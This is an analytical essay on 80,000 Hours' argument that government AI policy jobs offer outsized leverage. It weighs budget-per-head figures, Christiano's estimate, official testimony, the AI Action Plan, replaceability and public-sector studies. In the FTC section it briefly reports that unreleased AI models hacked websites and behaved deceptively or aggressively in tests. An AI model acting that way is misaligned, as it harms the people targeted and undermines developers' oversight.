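# The Government Leverage Argument for AI Policy Careers and Its Critics

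## The argument and what it assumes

The government leverage argument is a case for working in government, based on the claim that one official in the right post can affect more money, and more of the rules that others must follow, than the same person could in most other jobs. Leverage here means how much money or rule-making one person's work can change, relative to the effort it takes. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has made the case for nearly a decade. Since 2019 it has applied the argument to artificial intelligence, advising people who worry about where AI is heading to consider jobs in the US government.

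Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no careers advice on which jobs do the most good. The name refers to the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The charity publishes career guides, runs a job board and has advised more than 7,500 people one to one, all for free. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, and most of its money comes from the philanthropic foundation Coefficient Giving. More than 3,000 people have told the charity that they changed their career plans significantly because of it, so a mistake in its reasoning about government jobs would affect many careers.

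80,000 Hours makes the argument in pieces, across articles that span nine years. Put in order, the pieces come to five premises:

1. Governments spend very large sums and make binding rules, meaning laws, regulations and orders that companies or agencies must obey.
2. Elected leaders cannot supervise all of this, so officials and staff have discretion: they settle part of many decisions without being told what to do.
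3. A capable person has a fair chance of reaching a post with discretion.
4. That person would use the post better than whoever else would hold it.
5. AI is an area where government decisions matter greatly and where few officials are expert.

*AI policy in the US government*, the current review of these jobs by the charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that this work may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact.

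This is a claim about expected value. To find an expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The premises therefore multiply, roughly like this:

expected value ≈ chance of reaching the post × share of the decision its holder settles × improvement over whoever else would hold it × what is at stake

The argument can hold even when the odds are long, because enormous stakes can make up for small fractions elsewhere. But a factor close to zero leaves almost nothing, however large the government. The improvement can also be negative, in which case the same leverage multiplies the damage. 80,000 Hours warns that an official might tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that someone has the risks under control when nobody does, or hold back technology that would have done great good. A harmful policy is also much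 harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

### The evidence for each premise

The scale of government is easy to establish. The US federal budget is about $6.4 trillion a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills*, a general guide updated in December 2023. Only about $1.7 trillion of that is discretionary, meaning that Congress decides it each year; most of the rest goes to fixed programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Governments can also tax, regulate, break up monopolies and, ultimately, use force.

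80,000 Hours supports the premise about discretion by pointing out that Congress has 535 members and a president appoints around 4,000 people, too few to micromanage everything, so much of the work falls to staff. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff do 95 percent of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating the final text. The charity expects discretion to be widest where leaders want a change but do not care enough to supervise it, where they have a vague goal and no plan, and where small details have large effects.

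The argument's best example is Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who joined the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, in 1960. A month later she received her first drug to review, thalidomide, and she insisted on more rigorous tests despite heavy pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, but only 17 of them were born in the US. The case shows that a newcomer can matter enormously, but Kelsey's post let her hold up the manufacturer's application, a power that someone who writes briefing notes on AI for a deputy secretary does not have.

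80,000 Hours also points to the roughly $4 billion a year that companies spend on federal lobbying, which they would be unlikely to do if officials could not be persuaded. This is decent evidence that outsiders with money can influence the government. It is weaker evidence that a government employee can, because employees answer to superiors, while lobbyists work for outside clients.

The charity thinks motivated graduates of top universities have a fairly good chance of reaching an influential post, though it accepts that most federal employees never reach the senior ranks.

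The premise that the newcomer would do better than someone else has the least support. 80,000 Hours tells readers to make sure they have an "edge" over the typical employee, such as specialist knowledge, a habit of giving evidence-based advice, or more attention to long-term effects. Yet in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), the charity admits that it does not know how far extra concern about AI's long-term outcomes would improve on the decisions of a typical talented official. This uncertainty matters a great deal because that concern is what many of its readers would bring to the job.

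The shortage of expertise has better support. 80,000 Hours reports that senior staff in governments and leading AI companies struggled to find qualified people, and that at every national security and technology conference its staff had attended, speakers lamented the government's lack of AI knowledge. It adds that much of the demand was probably for engineers, which matters to anyone planning to enter the field with a policy degree. The complaint is still current. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, wrote that "Congress needs nerds" in one of two posts, listed in its *Publication Archive*, that it published in October 2026 on rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

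### Who does what in the US system

A person's discretion depends heavily on the kind of post. Congress passes federal laws and sets the budget. Each member has personal staff, who handle constituents' problems and a broad set of policy areas. Committee staff specialise, and they usually have more say over the text of a bill because committees amend bills and decide whether they go forward. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan. 80,000 Hours notes in its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, that a strong performer with few formal credentials can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The same person can lose the job when the member loses an election.

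Most people in the executive branch are career civil servants, who keep their jobs when the administration changes. They turn laws into detailed regulations, run programmes and enforce rules. Some of this work directly concerns AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what AI models can do. The Senior Executive Service (SES), the top tier of the career service, has about 7,000 positions.

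Around 4,000 political appointees rank just above most of the SES. The president, the vice president or agency heads choose them, the Senate must confirm the most senior, and they normally leave with the administration. 80,000 Hours rates their posts as more influential than civil service posts because appointees set the direction. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it takes so long to become senior there.

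A few offices combine the two groups. About 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, commonly called the White House, and only about a tenth of them are appointees. They cannot make laws, and they have small budgets, but they can steer the agencies and broker deals among them.

In the UK, ministers make the decisions, while politically neutral civil servants advise them, run the departments and carry out what they decide.

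### From budgets to jurisdiction

80,000 Hours' early advice strongly emphasized earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. According to *80,000 Hours*, a short history on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the charity began shifting around 2015 towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy.

80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of the UK civil service, *Policy-oriented government jobs*, still compared officials with donors. The charity wanted to show that a civil servant could do more good than someone who gives money away, so it needed a measure in pounds. It used budget per head, which is a government's budget divided by the number of officials at a given level. The profile opens with a story from 1997, when a new health minister, Alan Milburn, had orders to produce a health policy because his party did not have one. He met Graham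 Winyard, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, and by Winyard's account that meeting was the origin of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments work and are worth their cost. The story illustrates well how a vague goal can leave an official room to shape policy, but it is one participant's recollection, and Winyard was already close to the top of the civil service.

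Niel Bowerman's 2019 article on US AI policy, which 80,000 Hours revised in July 2023, used the same measure. 80,000 Hours gave four reasons for the career: the US government is powerful, the chance of an influential role is good enough to make the expected value substantial, few people in government understand advanced AI, and government experience opens other doors. The budget figures supported the second reason, alongside stories from federal employees that the charity had been unable to verify. It called the figures a very rough heuristic. It also noted that many important actions on AI would cost the government little, such as negotiating agreements that stop rivals from cutting corners on safety.

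That remark anticipated the later version of the case. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a change of direction in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the charity thought it plausible that companies would build it within a decade. The current review of US government jobs came later. It is undated, but it refers to an article on electoral politics that the charity first published in March 2026 and describes the midterm elections as still to come, so it most likely dates from between March and November 2026.

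This review no longer includes the budget table. 80,000 Hours now argues that the US government is probably the most consequential AI regulator in the world because it has legal authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the chip supply chain. It also argues that even fairly junior people can make a big difference, because leaders often defer to agency employees and congressional staff who know the subject. Finally, it considers implementation a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas. Implementation here means drafting language that holds up, getting details right and steering a policy through rival agencies.

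For AI, the argument from jurisdiction is better than the one from budgets. An export rule on chips costs little to write but binds some of the largest companies in the world, an effect that a table of spending would not show. But jurisdiction is much harder to divide by the number of officials, so readers have less to check. The claim about implementation is also more asserted than demonstrated. The main example in 80,000 Hours' review is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, aimed mostly at prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove deaths up until 2022. Better implementation would have helped somewhat, but the laws had the wrong main target, so the example is better evidence of the need to foresee how a threat will change.

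In February 2026, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter subscribers a post titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. Despite its title, the post is not a retraction. The only reason it gives is that the US policy world is huge and some roles are much more promising than others, and it doesn't estimate how many careers won't matter. The November 2025 guide gives the fuller reasoning. Specific people in specific places make AI policy, so 80,000 Hours tells job-seekers to ask whether an office controls money or relevant rules directly, or can reliably influence an office that does. Timing also matters, because much change happens in policy windows, which are short, hard-to-predict periods when a previously blocked change becomes possible. A person who works in a powerless office, or who starts learning the subject after the window has opened, may achieve very little.

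The advice that follows is to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs possible, and to stay flexible about where to use it. 80,000 Hours also suggests avoiding PhDs and other slow preparation if the key decisions look likely within a few years. This is consistent with its earlier US AI policy article, which said that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact but recommended the career because a few people might have a great deal. In the February post, however, the charity gives advice about particular jobs rather than the career as a whole, since an average across all officials is a poor guide to any one job offer.

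### Where the objections fall

The objection that one official rarely decides anything alone challenges the premise about discretion. It disputes how much of the government's power any one official holds, not the power itself. 80,000 Hours concedes much of this, noting that many of the civil servants it has spoken to do not feel they have much influence. It replies that one person usually does not change the outcome but occasionally does.

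The argument assumes that the newcomer would do better than whoever else would hold the job. Replaceability, the extent to which the next-best candidate would have achieved the same result, counts against this premise. An official may have wide discretion and use it well but still have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. This objection is weaker if the premise about scarce expertise holds, because when few applicants understand AI, the next-best candidate may be much worse. The gap shrinks as more trained people apply.

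Slow or uncertain influence is a problem for the premise about reaching a post with discretion, because someone may have a fair chance of reaching such a post during their career but not of reaching it in time to affect important decisions. Their influence is also uncertain once they are there, since 80,000 Hours warns that it can be hard to know whether a policy one helped to enact did any good. Delay is the more pressing worry for AI because the most important decisions may come within a few years. If an agency settles a rule in 2028, someone who reaches a senior post in 2035 will have had no say in it.

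## Estimating how much one official controls

80,000 Hours has published two kinds of estimates of how much government money one person can influence. The simpler is budget per head. The other starts with all public spending and subtracts everyone else's share, step by step, until one person's share is left.

### Budget per head

For the US, 80,000 Hours divides the discretionary budget by four different headcounts:

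| Group | Approximate number | Published budget per head, per year | Recalculated with $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| SES and political appointees together | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

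The main text of the US AI policy article gives a discretionary budget of $1.2 trillion, but the published figures match only a budget of $1.7 trillion. A footnote gives $1.7 trillion as the total by 2022, up from the earlier amount, so 80,000 Hours apparently updated the table but not the sentence. Using the lower total would reduce every figure by about 30 percent, which matters little for a measure this rough.

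Double counting matters much more. Each of the four rows divides the same $1.7 trillion, so together they account for $6.8 trillion. An appointee, the SES member who reports to that appointee and the analyst two levels down cannot all control the same dollar. 80,000 Hours concedes this. It describes the figures as closer to an upper bound, and guesses that they greatly overstate the influence of junior people and understate that of senior people. They can only understate the influence of some senior people, such as a cabinet secretary, who may be far above the average for appointees. That average, $425 million, cannot itself be too low, because it is calculated as if appointees controlled every discretionary dollar, with nothing left for Congress or the civil service.

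In its general guide to policy skills, 80,000 Hours also uses the whole $6.4 trillion budget to calculate that members of Congress and appointees oversee an average of more than $1 billion each. Counting only discretionary spending reduces the average to about $375 million.

An average over the whole government is also a poor guide to AI. The Defense Department's budget is more than $800 billion, nearly half the discretionary total, and an AI specialist at the Commerce Department has no say over it. According to the November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours, federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications, $1 billion on supercomputing for AI and $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024. Together these come to less than 1 percent of discretionary spending.

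The UK version divides £802 billion by 5,100 senior civil servants to get £157 million each. 80,000 Hours used the UK's total budget, which includes pensions and benefits, so this figure isn't comparable to the American $142 million. The same method would give about $530 million for each SES member and appointee in the US. The charity's figure for a single department is more informative. The Department for International Development, which then ran the UK's foreign aid, spent £10 billion a year and had 90 senior civil servants, or £111 million each.

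80,000 Hours estimates an official's impact as a fraction of these sums. It guesses, from what it calls rough impressions, that a talented civil servant could improve how well a budget is spent by 1 to 10 percent, perhaps worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year. That fits the figure of £6 million per civil servant at graduate-scheme level or above, since 1 to 10 percent of £6 million is £60,000 to £600,000. Even this calculation assumes that the official fully controls the £6 million.

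### Christiano's estimate for a politician

Paul Christiano, now best known for his research on AI alignment, tried the other approach in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* contains his calculation for someone with an Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) who wants to enter British politics. The core of it is:

1/300 × 1/16 × £720 billion = £150 million

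The £720 billion is UK public spending in 2013. The 1/300 is one ambitious PPE graduate's estimated share of the influence that MPs and ministers have, and Christiano multiplied two estimates to get it. The first is that PPE graduates held about 1/6 of that influence. They made up about 5 percent of MPs and 20 to 25 percent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet, and he chose a value in between because he thought ministers had more influence than ordinary MPs. The second is that one ambitious graduate's share of the PPE total was 1/50. About 200 UK students took the degree each year, and conversations with some of them suggested that between a fifth and a third were committed to a political career. The headcounts are data, but the weighting of ministers against MPs and the fraction of committed students are judgements.

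The 1/16 is an estimate of the share of spending that MPs and ministers influence, and it is almost entirely guesswork. Christiano gave half of all influence over policy to voters. He split the rest equally between party politics on one side and bureaucrats, regulators and international bodies on the other, then gave MPs and ministers half of the party-political share, or 1/8 of the total. He halved that to 1/16 because officials and others decide much of how policies are carried out. He found no academic consensus on any of these splits, and relied on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook.

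Four guesses of one half multiply to 1/16. The £150 million estimate would fall to about £30 million if each guess were one third, and rise to about £475 million if each were two thirds. The evidence he cites doesn't rule out either figure.

Christiano then made two deductions, both of which he labelled judgement calls. A politician with unusual goals has to bargain for support, which he thought could use up as much as three quarters of their influence. Politicians also work largely by shifting norms and precedents over many years, which makes it hard to achieve anything specific, so he kept only between 1/5 and 1/2 of the remainder. Together the deductions reduce £150 million to between £7.5 million and £75 million. The lower end applies to narrow aims, such as getting money for a particular organisation, while broad aims, such as more use of evidence in policy, would be nearer the top.

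He said the estimate could be off by a factor of about ten or more. He also called his assumptions conservative throughout but expected further research to lower the estimate, which suggests he was not fully confident that they were conservative. The result also depends heavily on the person, and the range drops to roughly £1 million to £10 million for Oxford and Cambridge graduates as a whole.

Christiano's figure is not directly comparable with the £157 million. It covers a whole career and already allows for the likelihood that the graduate never wins office, while budget per head covers one year and assumes that the person has the job. But his fractions can be used to correct the civil service figure. He gave policy half the influence over spending, and bureaucrats, regulators and international bodies a quarter of the influence over policy. That gives them an eighth of the influence over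 spending, which reduces the £157 million to about £20 million a year. Senior civil servants would also have some share of the half that he assigned to implementation, though they would have to divide it with the staff below them. These fractions are still guesses, but they account for the influence of voters and ministers.

### Testimony from officials

Both methods depend on how much discretion officials have, and the best available evidence is what officials report. In 80,000 Hours' most striking example, a junior civil servant at the UK Treasury worked on a review of one department's spending. Ministers were examining only larger sums, and she determined how £250 million was spent in her policy area. That is about 40 times the budget per head at her level, so an average can badly understate how much a well-placed junior official can influence. However, she had to persuade senior civil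 servants, who could have refused, so only part of the £250 million can be credited to her.

Most of the mid-level and senior US federal employees that 80,000 Hours interviewed could name a large positive effect of their work. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, some that they had saved Americans hundreds of millions, and some that they had moved billions to what they considered better uses. The charity did not vet these stories and concludes only that such employees feel they can sometimes have a large influence. Successful people probably remember their successes, so the stories are poor evidence of how often officials have this much influence.

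The same employees said they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things. They thought they had more often stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours finds this encouraging, because it means an official can do good without getting anything new adopted. Stopping a policy is usually easier than getting one adopted in a large bureaucracy, where many people have to agree before anything happens. But the benefit is harder to check, since nobody can observe the damage a blocked policy would have done.

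Junior staff in Congress can have discretion because their superiors are busy. One junior staff member told 80,000 Hours that chiefs of staff spend so much time managing the office that they have to defer to legislative assistants on policy details.

A UK civil servant with decades of experience in several departments estimates that ministers accept their civil servants' recommendation more than 95 percent of the time, and that civil servants make 90 percent of detailed decisions. The official also estimates that 90 percent of those decisions keep things as they are, so civil servants change something in about 9 percent of all detailed decisions. This is still a lot of decisions across a whole government, and the official thinks there is vast scope for impact in new or neglected areas, where civil servants set the agenda. The official adds that influence does not closely follow seniority,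 which fits the Treasury story.

The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence of civil servants' power than it looks because, by the same account, they always try to fit their recommendations to the government's agenda and the minister's wishes. A minister who accepts such a recommendation has not given up control of the decision.

A former civil servant from Singapore, replying to the UK official, was less hopeful. This person had joined to do evidence-based policy-making but joked that the job was often "policy-based evidence-making". Colleagues met new ideas with a dead-eyed stare because ideas meant more work, and they deferred to elected politicians but not to peers or juniors. The UK official accepted that the friction was real but replied that a skilled person can use it by offering small, easy steps that make colleagues look good. The two largely agree on how a bureaucracy works but disagree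 about how many people have the skill and patience to influence one, and neither offers evidence on that.

### Control over rules

Neither estimate covers regulation. Christiano thought a similar calculation might be possible there, by estimating how much regulation changes what companies do and dividing that effect among the people responsible, but he expected this to be much harder than counting money. For now, looking at particular cases is a better way to judge how much control an official has over regulation.

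Dean Ball's work on the AI Action Plan is unusually well documented. In January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to produce a plan for AI within 180 days. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior policy adviser in mid-April, and the government published the plan on 23 July. By 11 August he had announced that he was leaving, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Shortly afterwards he gave Statecraft an interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, in which he explained how he had done the work.

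OSTP has no formal power over the agencies and no budget to distribute. But it led the writing of the plan, and Ball "held the pen" for most of the drafting. Agencies sent in comments that often conflicted, and whoever holds the pen decides between them. Ball also designed the approval process. He feared that letting every agency comment on everything would cause delays and leaks, so he sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and the ones grouped with them. This created 20 to 40 small parallel negotiations. Agencies saw the complete plan only at the last minute, and he asked them to approve only their own parts.

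Ball formed his ideas and did most of his research before joining the White House. By late April, roughly two weeks after he arrived, the draft was already about 75 percent like the published version. He concluded that the White House is a bad place to develop new ideas because there is so little time, which supports 80,000 Hours' advice to build expertise early. Luck also helped, because much of the National Security Council's work on AI passed to Ball by default when Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the council in late May.

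The president had set the goal in advance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the January order contained a one-sentence policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. Ball could choose how to pursue that goal but could not replace it. He was also not formally the author. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the authors as Rubio, OSTP's director Michael Kratsios and the president's AI adviser David Sacks, and all three had reason to reject anything they could not defend.

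The plan did not bind anyone either. It contains more than 90 recommendations, and Ball says it consists of "shoulds" with no "shalls". The binding parts were in the accompanying executive orders, which went through separate negotiations with the agencies. Ball had little influence over export controls on AI chips, which are among the strongest US rules on AI, because the Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules. He favoured a global licensing rule for chips but omitted it from the plan for that reason, and he argued for it publicly only after he had left his post.

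Ball considers implementation harder. If an agency does not act, White House staff first try to persuade it, and if that fails they need someone powerful, such as the president's chief of staff, to intervene. Ball told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that implementation takes a separate set of skills, which he lacks. Some agencies did cite the plan to justify work it did not directly call for, which is real influence. But most of this is Ball's own account, which is good evidence that a mid-ranking adviser can shape the wording and contents of a national strategy, and much weaker evidence about how far the strategy changed what agencies did.

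The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is almost the opposite case. It can compel companies to act, but the main decisions appear to come from the top. The agency began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, for the news site Axios, that each company had received more than 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests.

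The FTC already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so its officials could apply that power to a new kind of product without Congress passing an AI law. Twelve days after the subpoenas, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The company was pitching its shares to investors at the time and had good reason to disclose every serious risk, so the statement does not show that changes were likely. Still, the case shows how a few officials can affect the largest AI companies at very little cost to the government.

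It is unclear how much of this an individual staff member decided. Staff lawyers presumably drafted the 50 pages, and their choice of questions affects what evidence the agency will have if it sues. But the decision to pursue the leading AI companies fits a wider push by the administration. As part of that push, the president's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. An FTC lawyer probably had considerable discretion over how to run the investigation but little say in whether to open it.

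### Why a few posts hold most of the control

In both cases, control depended on holding a particular position in the process. 80,000 Hours approaches the choice of job the same way in its November 2025 guide, which lists five kinds of institution as its best guesses for where to work on AI policy: the White House, federal departments, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. All else equal, 80,000 Hours expects federal work to have a higher ceiling for impact than state work, and it warns that think tanks have only sporadic influence because they are far from decision-makers.

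Within Congress, 80,000 Hours favors committees over the personal offices of individual members. The journalist Robert Kaiser observed that committee staff can have more influence over the substance of a law than the committee's members. 80,000 Hours also favors the majority party, because it controls the committee chairs and decides which bills come to a vote. A Senate office is usually better than a House office, partly because a single senator can stall legislation. These rules assume all else is equal, which 80,000 Hours admits is a large assumption, since one influential member can outweigh an entire committee. Offices also differ in how much they let junior staff do, which an applicant can learn only by talking to people who have worked there.

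Fewer than one in a thousand people in the executive branch are White House staff, but they help prepare the president's budget proposal and executive orders, and they are close enough to the president to act within hours in a crisis. The guide highlights five offices: the White House Office, the Office of Management and Budget, the National Security Council, OSTP and the Office of the Vice President. State governments are a partial exception to the preference for federal posts. Their staffs are smaller and have less technical expertise, so one capable hire can matter more, although Congress can often override state laws.

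The office with the most power over a policy can also change. According to Ball, White House staff heavily influenced the chip export controls under President Biden, while the second Trump administration has largely left such rules to the Commerce Department. Someone who joined the White House to work on export controls could have found a few years later that Commerce was making most of the decisions.

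A department's leaders can also take discretion back. Statecraft's interviewer cited reports from May 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract worth more than $100,000. More than 200 contracts from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration alone were waiting for his approval, some for office supplies. On the budget-per-head measure, the average federal employee in Washington oversees $4.6 million a year, but under Lutnick's rule a Commerce employee could not have approved a $150,000 contract.

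## Comparing a hire with the next-best candidate and with other jobs

*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, a 2015 post by 80,000 Hours, explains replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and done most of the operations, so her choice probably saved fewer than 100 lives. In its early days, the charity sometimes suggested that the good a person does directly in a job is typically close to zero after allowing for what a replacement would have done.

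The 2015 post retreated from that view. 80,000 Hours still held that people do less good in a job than it appears, but warned against assuming the difference is large. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, or the best applicant might be much better than the second best. The applicant who loses out is also free to do good somewhere else.

Small changes in these assumptions greatly change the estimate. If the runner-up would have saved 90 of the surgeon's 100 patients, hiring the surgeon saves 10 more. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the hospital would have found nobody else, her expected impact rises to 28 lives (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10). If the displaced runner-up then saves 30 people at another hospital who would otherwise have died, it rises to 52 (28 + 0.8 × 30), since there is a runner-up to displace in four cases out of five.

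A real applicant rarely knows any of these numbers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire its first choice, and otherwise giving more weight to personal fit, career capital and whether the organisation does important work. It also apologised that its earlier message might have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

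### The runner-up for a government AI job

Some government posts are much more likely than others to stay empty. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that government jobs attracted less competition than similarly influential jobs in industry, because many people prefer industry's pay and freedom. Much of the unmet demand is probably for engineers, so a machine learning engineer who accepts a federal salary may well fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. But the charity described committee jobs in Congress as more competitive than jobs with individual members, and the route from academia or a think tank to a political appointment as extremely competitive. The posts that give their holders the most control are probably the least likely to stay empty.

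An entrant to a competitive post has to be better than a strong runner-up, which is why 80,000 Hours insists on an "edge" over the typical official. An employer can check knowledge of AI at an interview. Concern for AI's long-term effects is harder to assess, and even 80,000 Hours is unsure how much it helps. It can help only when it leads an official to make a different and better choice than a colleague would. An official who fears a catastrophe in 20 years and one who fears a scandal next year might both want a company to test its model for hacking ability before release. They are more likely to disagree about a rule with immediate drawbacks and distant benefits, and the concerned official's choice will be better only if that official is right about the benefits.

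The displaced candidate's next job matters most when both candidates want similar things. If the runner-up also worries about AI catastrophe and joins another agency or a think tank, the cause gains a second worker. If the runner-up mainly wants to use AI to speed up benefit claims, they may still do good elsewhere, but little of it will reduce the risk that the entrant cares about. But a runner-up with such different aims would also have used the post differently, so the entrant changes more by taking it.

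The gap also depends on how many people follow the same advice. 80,000 Hours estimated that the US government needed at least 20 senior people familiar with advanced AI. If one entrant in ten reaches a senior role, filling those roles would take about 200 entrants. The charity accepted that each additional person would matter less as the field filled up, but thought in 2023 that the field was far from full.

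### What happens when one official replaces another

Economists can measure how much the individual matters where many officials do the same job and move between offices. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. They used the text of the contracts to group near-identical goods, then compared the prices different procurement officers paid. The individual officers and the organisations that wanted the goods together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in price, with roughly half due to each.

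When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, the prices it paid fell by 18 percent on average. Best and colleagues ranked the officers by what they had paid when buying for other organisations, so the result is not circular. They found no sign that prices were already falling before the switch, and prices rose by a similar amount when an organisation switched the other way. This is strong evidence that the officers caused the difference. But the 18 percent figure compares the best quarter with the worst, and two finalists for the same job would usually be closer than that.

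Managers also affected productivity in Italy's social security agency. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed managers as they rotated between the agency's offices, using quarterly data from 2011 to 2017 on each office's output per full-time worker. A manager one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five in six managers, raised productivity by 10 percent. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring, so the result is of little use for judging whether the better managers made better decisions.

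A later Italian study gives more direct evidence about replacements. Italy capped top public salaries in 2014, and *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that capped managers became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector. The most productive were especially likely to leave. The reform lowered the productivity of public management by about 2 percent, which suggests that the government could not fully replace the people it lost.

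The main contrary evidence comes from English public hospitals, which employ 4,500 people on average. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, collected data on 469 chief executives between 2000 and 2013. They focused on 95 who had run more than one hospital for at least two years each, and found little evidence that a chief executive made a consistent difference to staffing, waiting times, death rates, finances or staff satisfaction across hospitals. A chief executive who had an unusually good result at one hospital typically did not repeat it at another. Hospitals nevertheless paid some chief executives persistently more than others, so their boards evidently believed the individual mattered.

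Janke and colleagues found little sign that the best chief executives had gone to the hardest hospitals. They found some evidence that short tenures, typically about three years, were a cause, and that particular people suited particular hospitals. They also suggest that political targets may have distorted priorities, or that a hospital may be too complex for one person to change quickly. A senior official in a large department could face all of these difficulties.

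In Chile, by contrast, Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) found in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* that competitive recruitment and better pay for public hospital chief executives cut hospital deaths by 8 percent, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. The improvement came from hospitals that recruited better chief executives. Both hospital studies can be right, because in England one experienced health manager usually replaced another, while in Chile people who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training. For AI posts, this suggests that an entrant who knows the subject makes much more difference by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone without that knowledge than by narrowly beating another well-qualified applicant.

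But prices and processing speed are weak guides to policy work. A Russian procurement officer's only instruction is to pay the lowest price within the rules, and few people would dispute that paying less for the same medicine is better. Officials who write an AI rule may disagree about whether it should exist. Several of them draft it together, and only once, so nobody can compare the result with what another official would have produced. Faster processing isn't necessarily an improvement either, because an office can get faster at issuing bad rules.

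One part of the Russian study is more relevant to policy. For some goods, the government favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders who offered foreign-made goods only 85 percent of their bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this rule cut prices by 12 percent when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but by only 0.7 percent when the most effective quarter did. This difference supports 80,000 Hours' emphasis on implementation, though it also means that a good drafter needs to know who will carry out the rule.

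### Would another reviewer have approved thalidomide?

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is the most famous case of one official making a difference, but accounts of it usually don't consider what another reviewer would have done. US law at the time allowed a drug application to take effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a passive reviewer would have let thalidomide through. The American manufacturer applied in September 1960, and the German maker did not withdraw the drug until November 1961, after doctors had connected it with birth defects. Another reviewer would have had to resist the company for more than a year to get the same result.

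The damage elsewhere suggests that ordinary caution was not enough, but Britain, for example, had no official body to check the safety of new drugs before sale, so its experience does not show what a different American reviewer would have done. Kelsey also worked with a chemist and another pharmacologist who found faults in the application, and they would presumably have raised those faults with any medical reviewer. Nobody can establish what the next person in line would have done, but a more compliant reviewer could plausibly have approved the drug, and even a modest chance of that would mean Kelsey prevented a great deal of harm in expectation.

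The case is also a poor guide to how often this happens, because people remember it for its outcome. Reviewers who demanded more data about drugs that turned out to be safe did not become famous. Kelsey's advantages were her scientific training and her refusal to give way, and she used them for a purpose set by law, so she did not need aims of her own.

### When an official's aims differ from the government's

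Defenders of the leverage argument have one reply to replaceability that does rely on the entrant and the runner-up having different aims. Officials tend to pursue whatever their superiors measure. English hospital chief executives, for instance, could lose their jobs for missing key targets, which for most of the period concerned finances and waiting times. If the runner-up would have worked towards the measured target, then almost all the good an entrant does by working towards something unmeasured, such as a lower chance of AI catastrophe, is good that nobody else in the post would have attempted.

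Voters did not choose the entrant's aims. Career officials in Britain and the US must carry out a government's lawful policies whether or not they agree with them. An official who bends a vague instruction towards a private goal is using power that belongs to someone else. People who find this acceptable for AI safety might object if a colleague quietly did the same to weaken safety rules they thought were a mistake.

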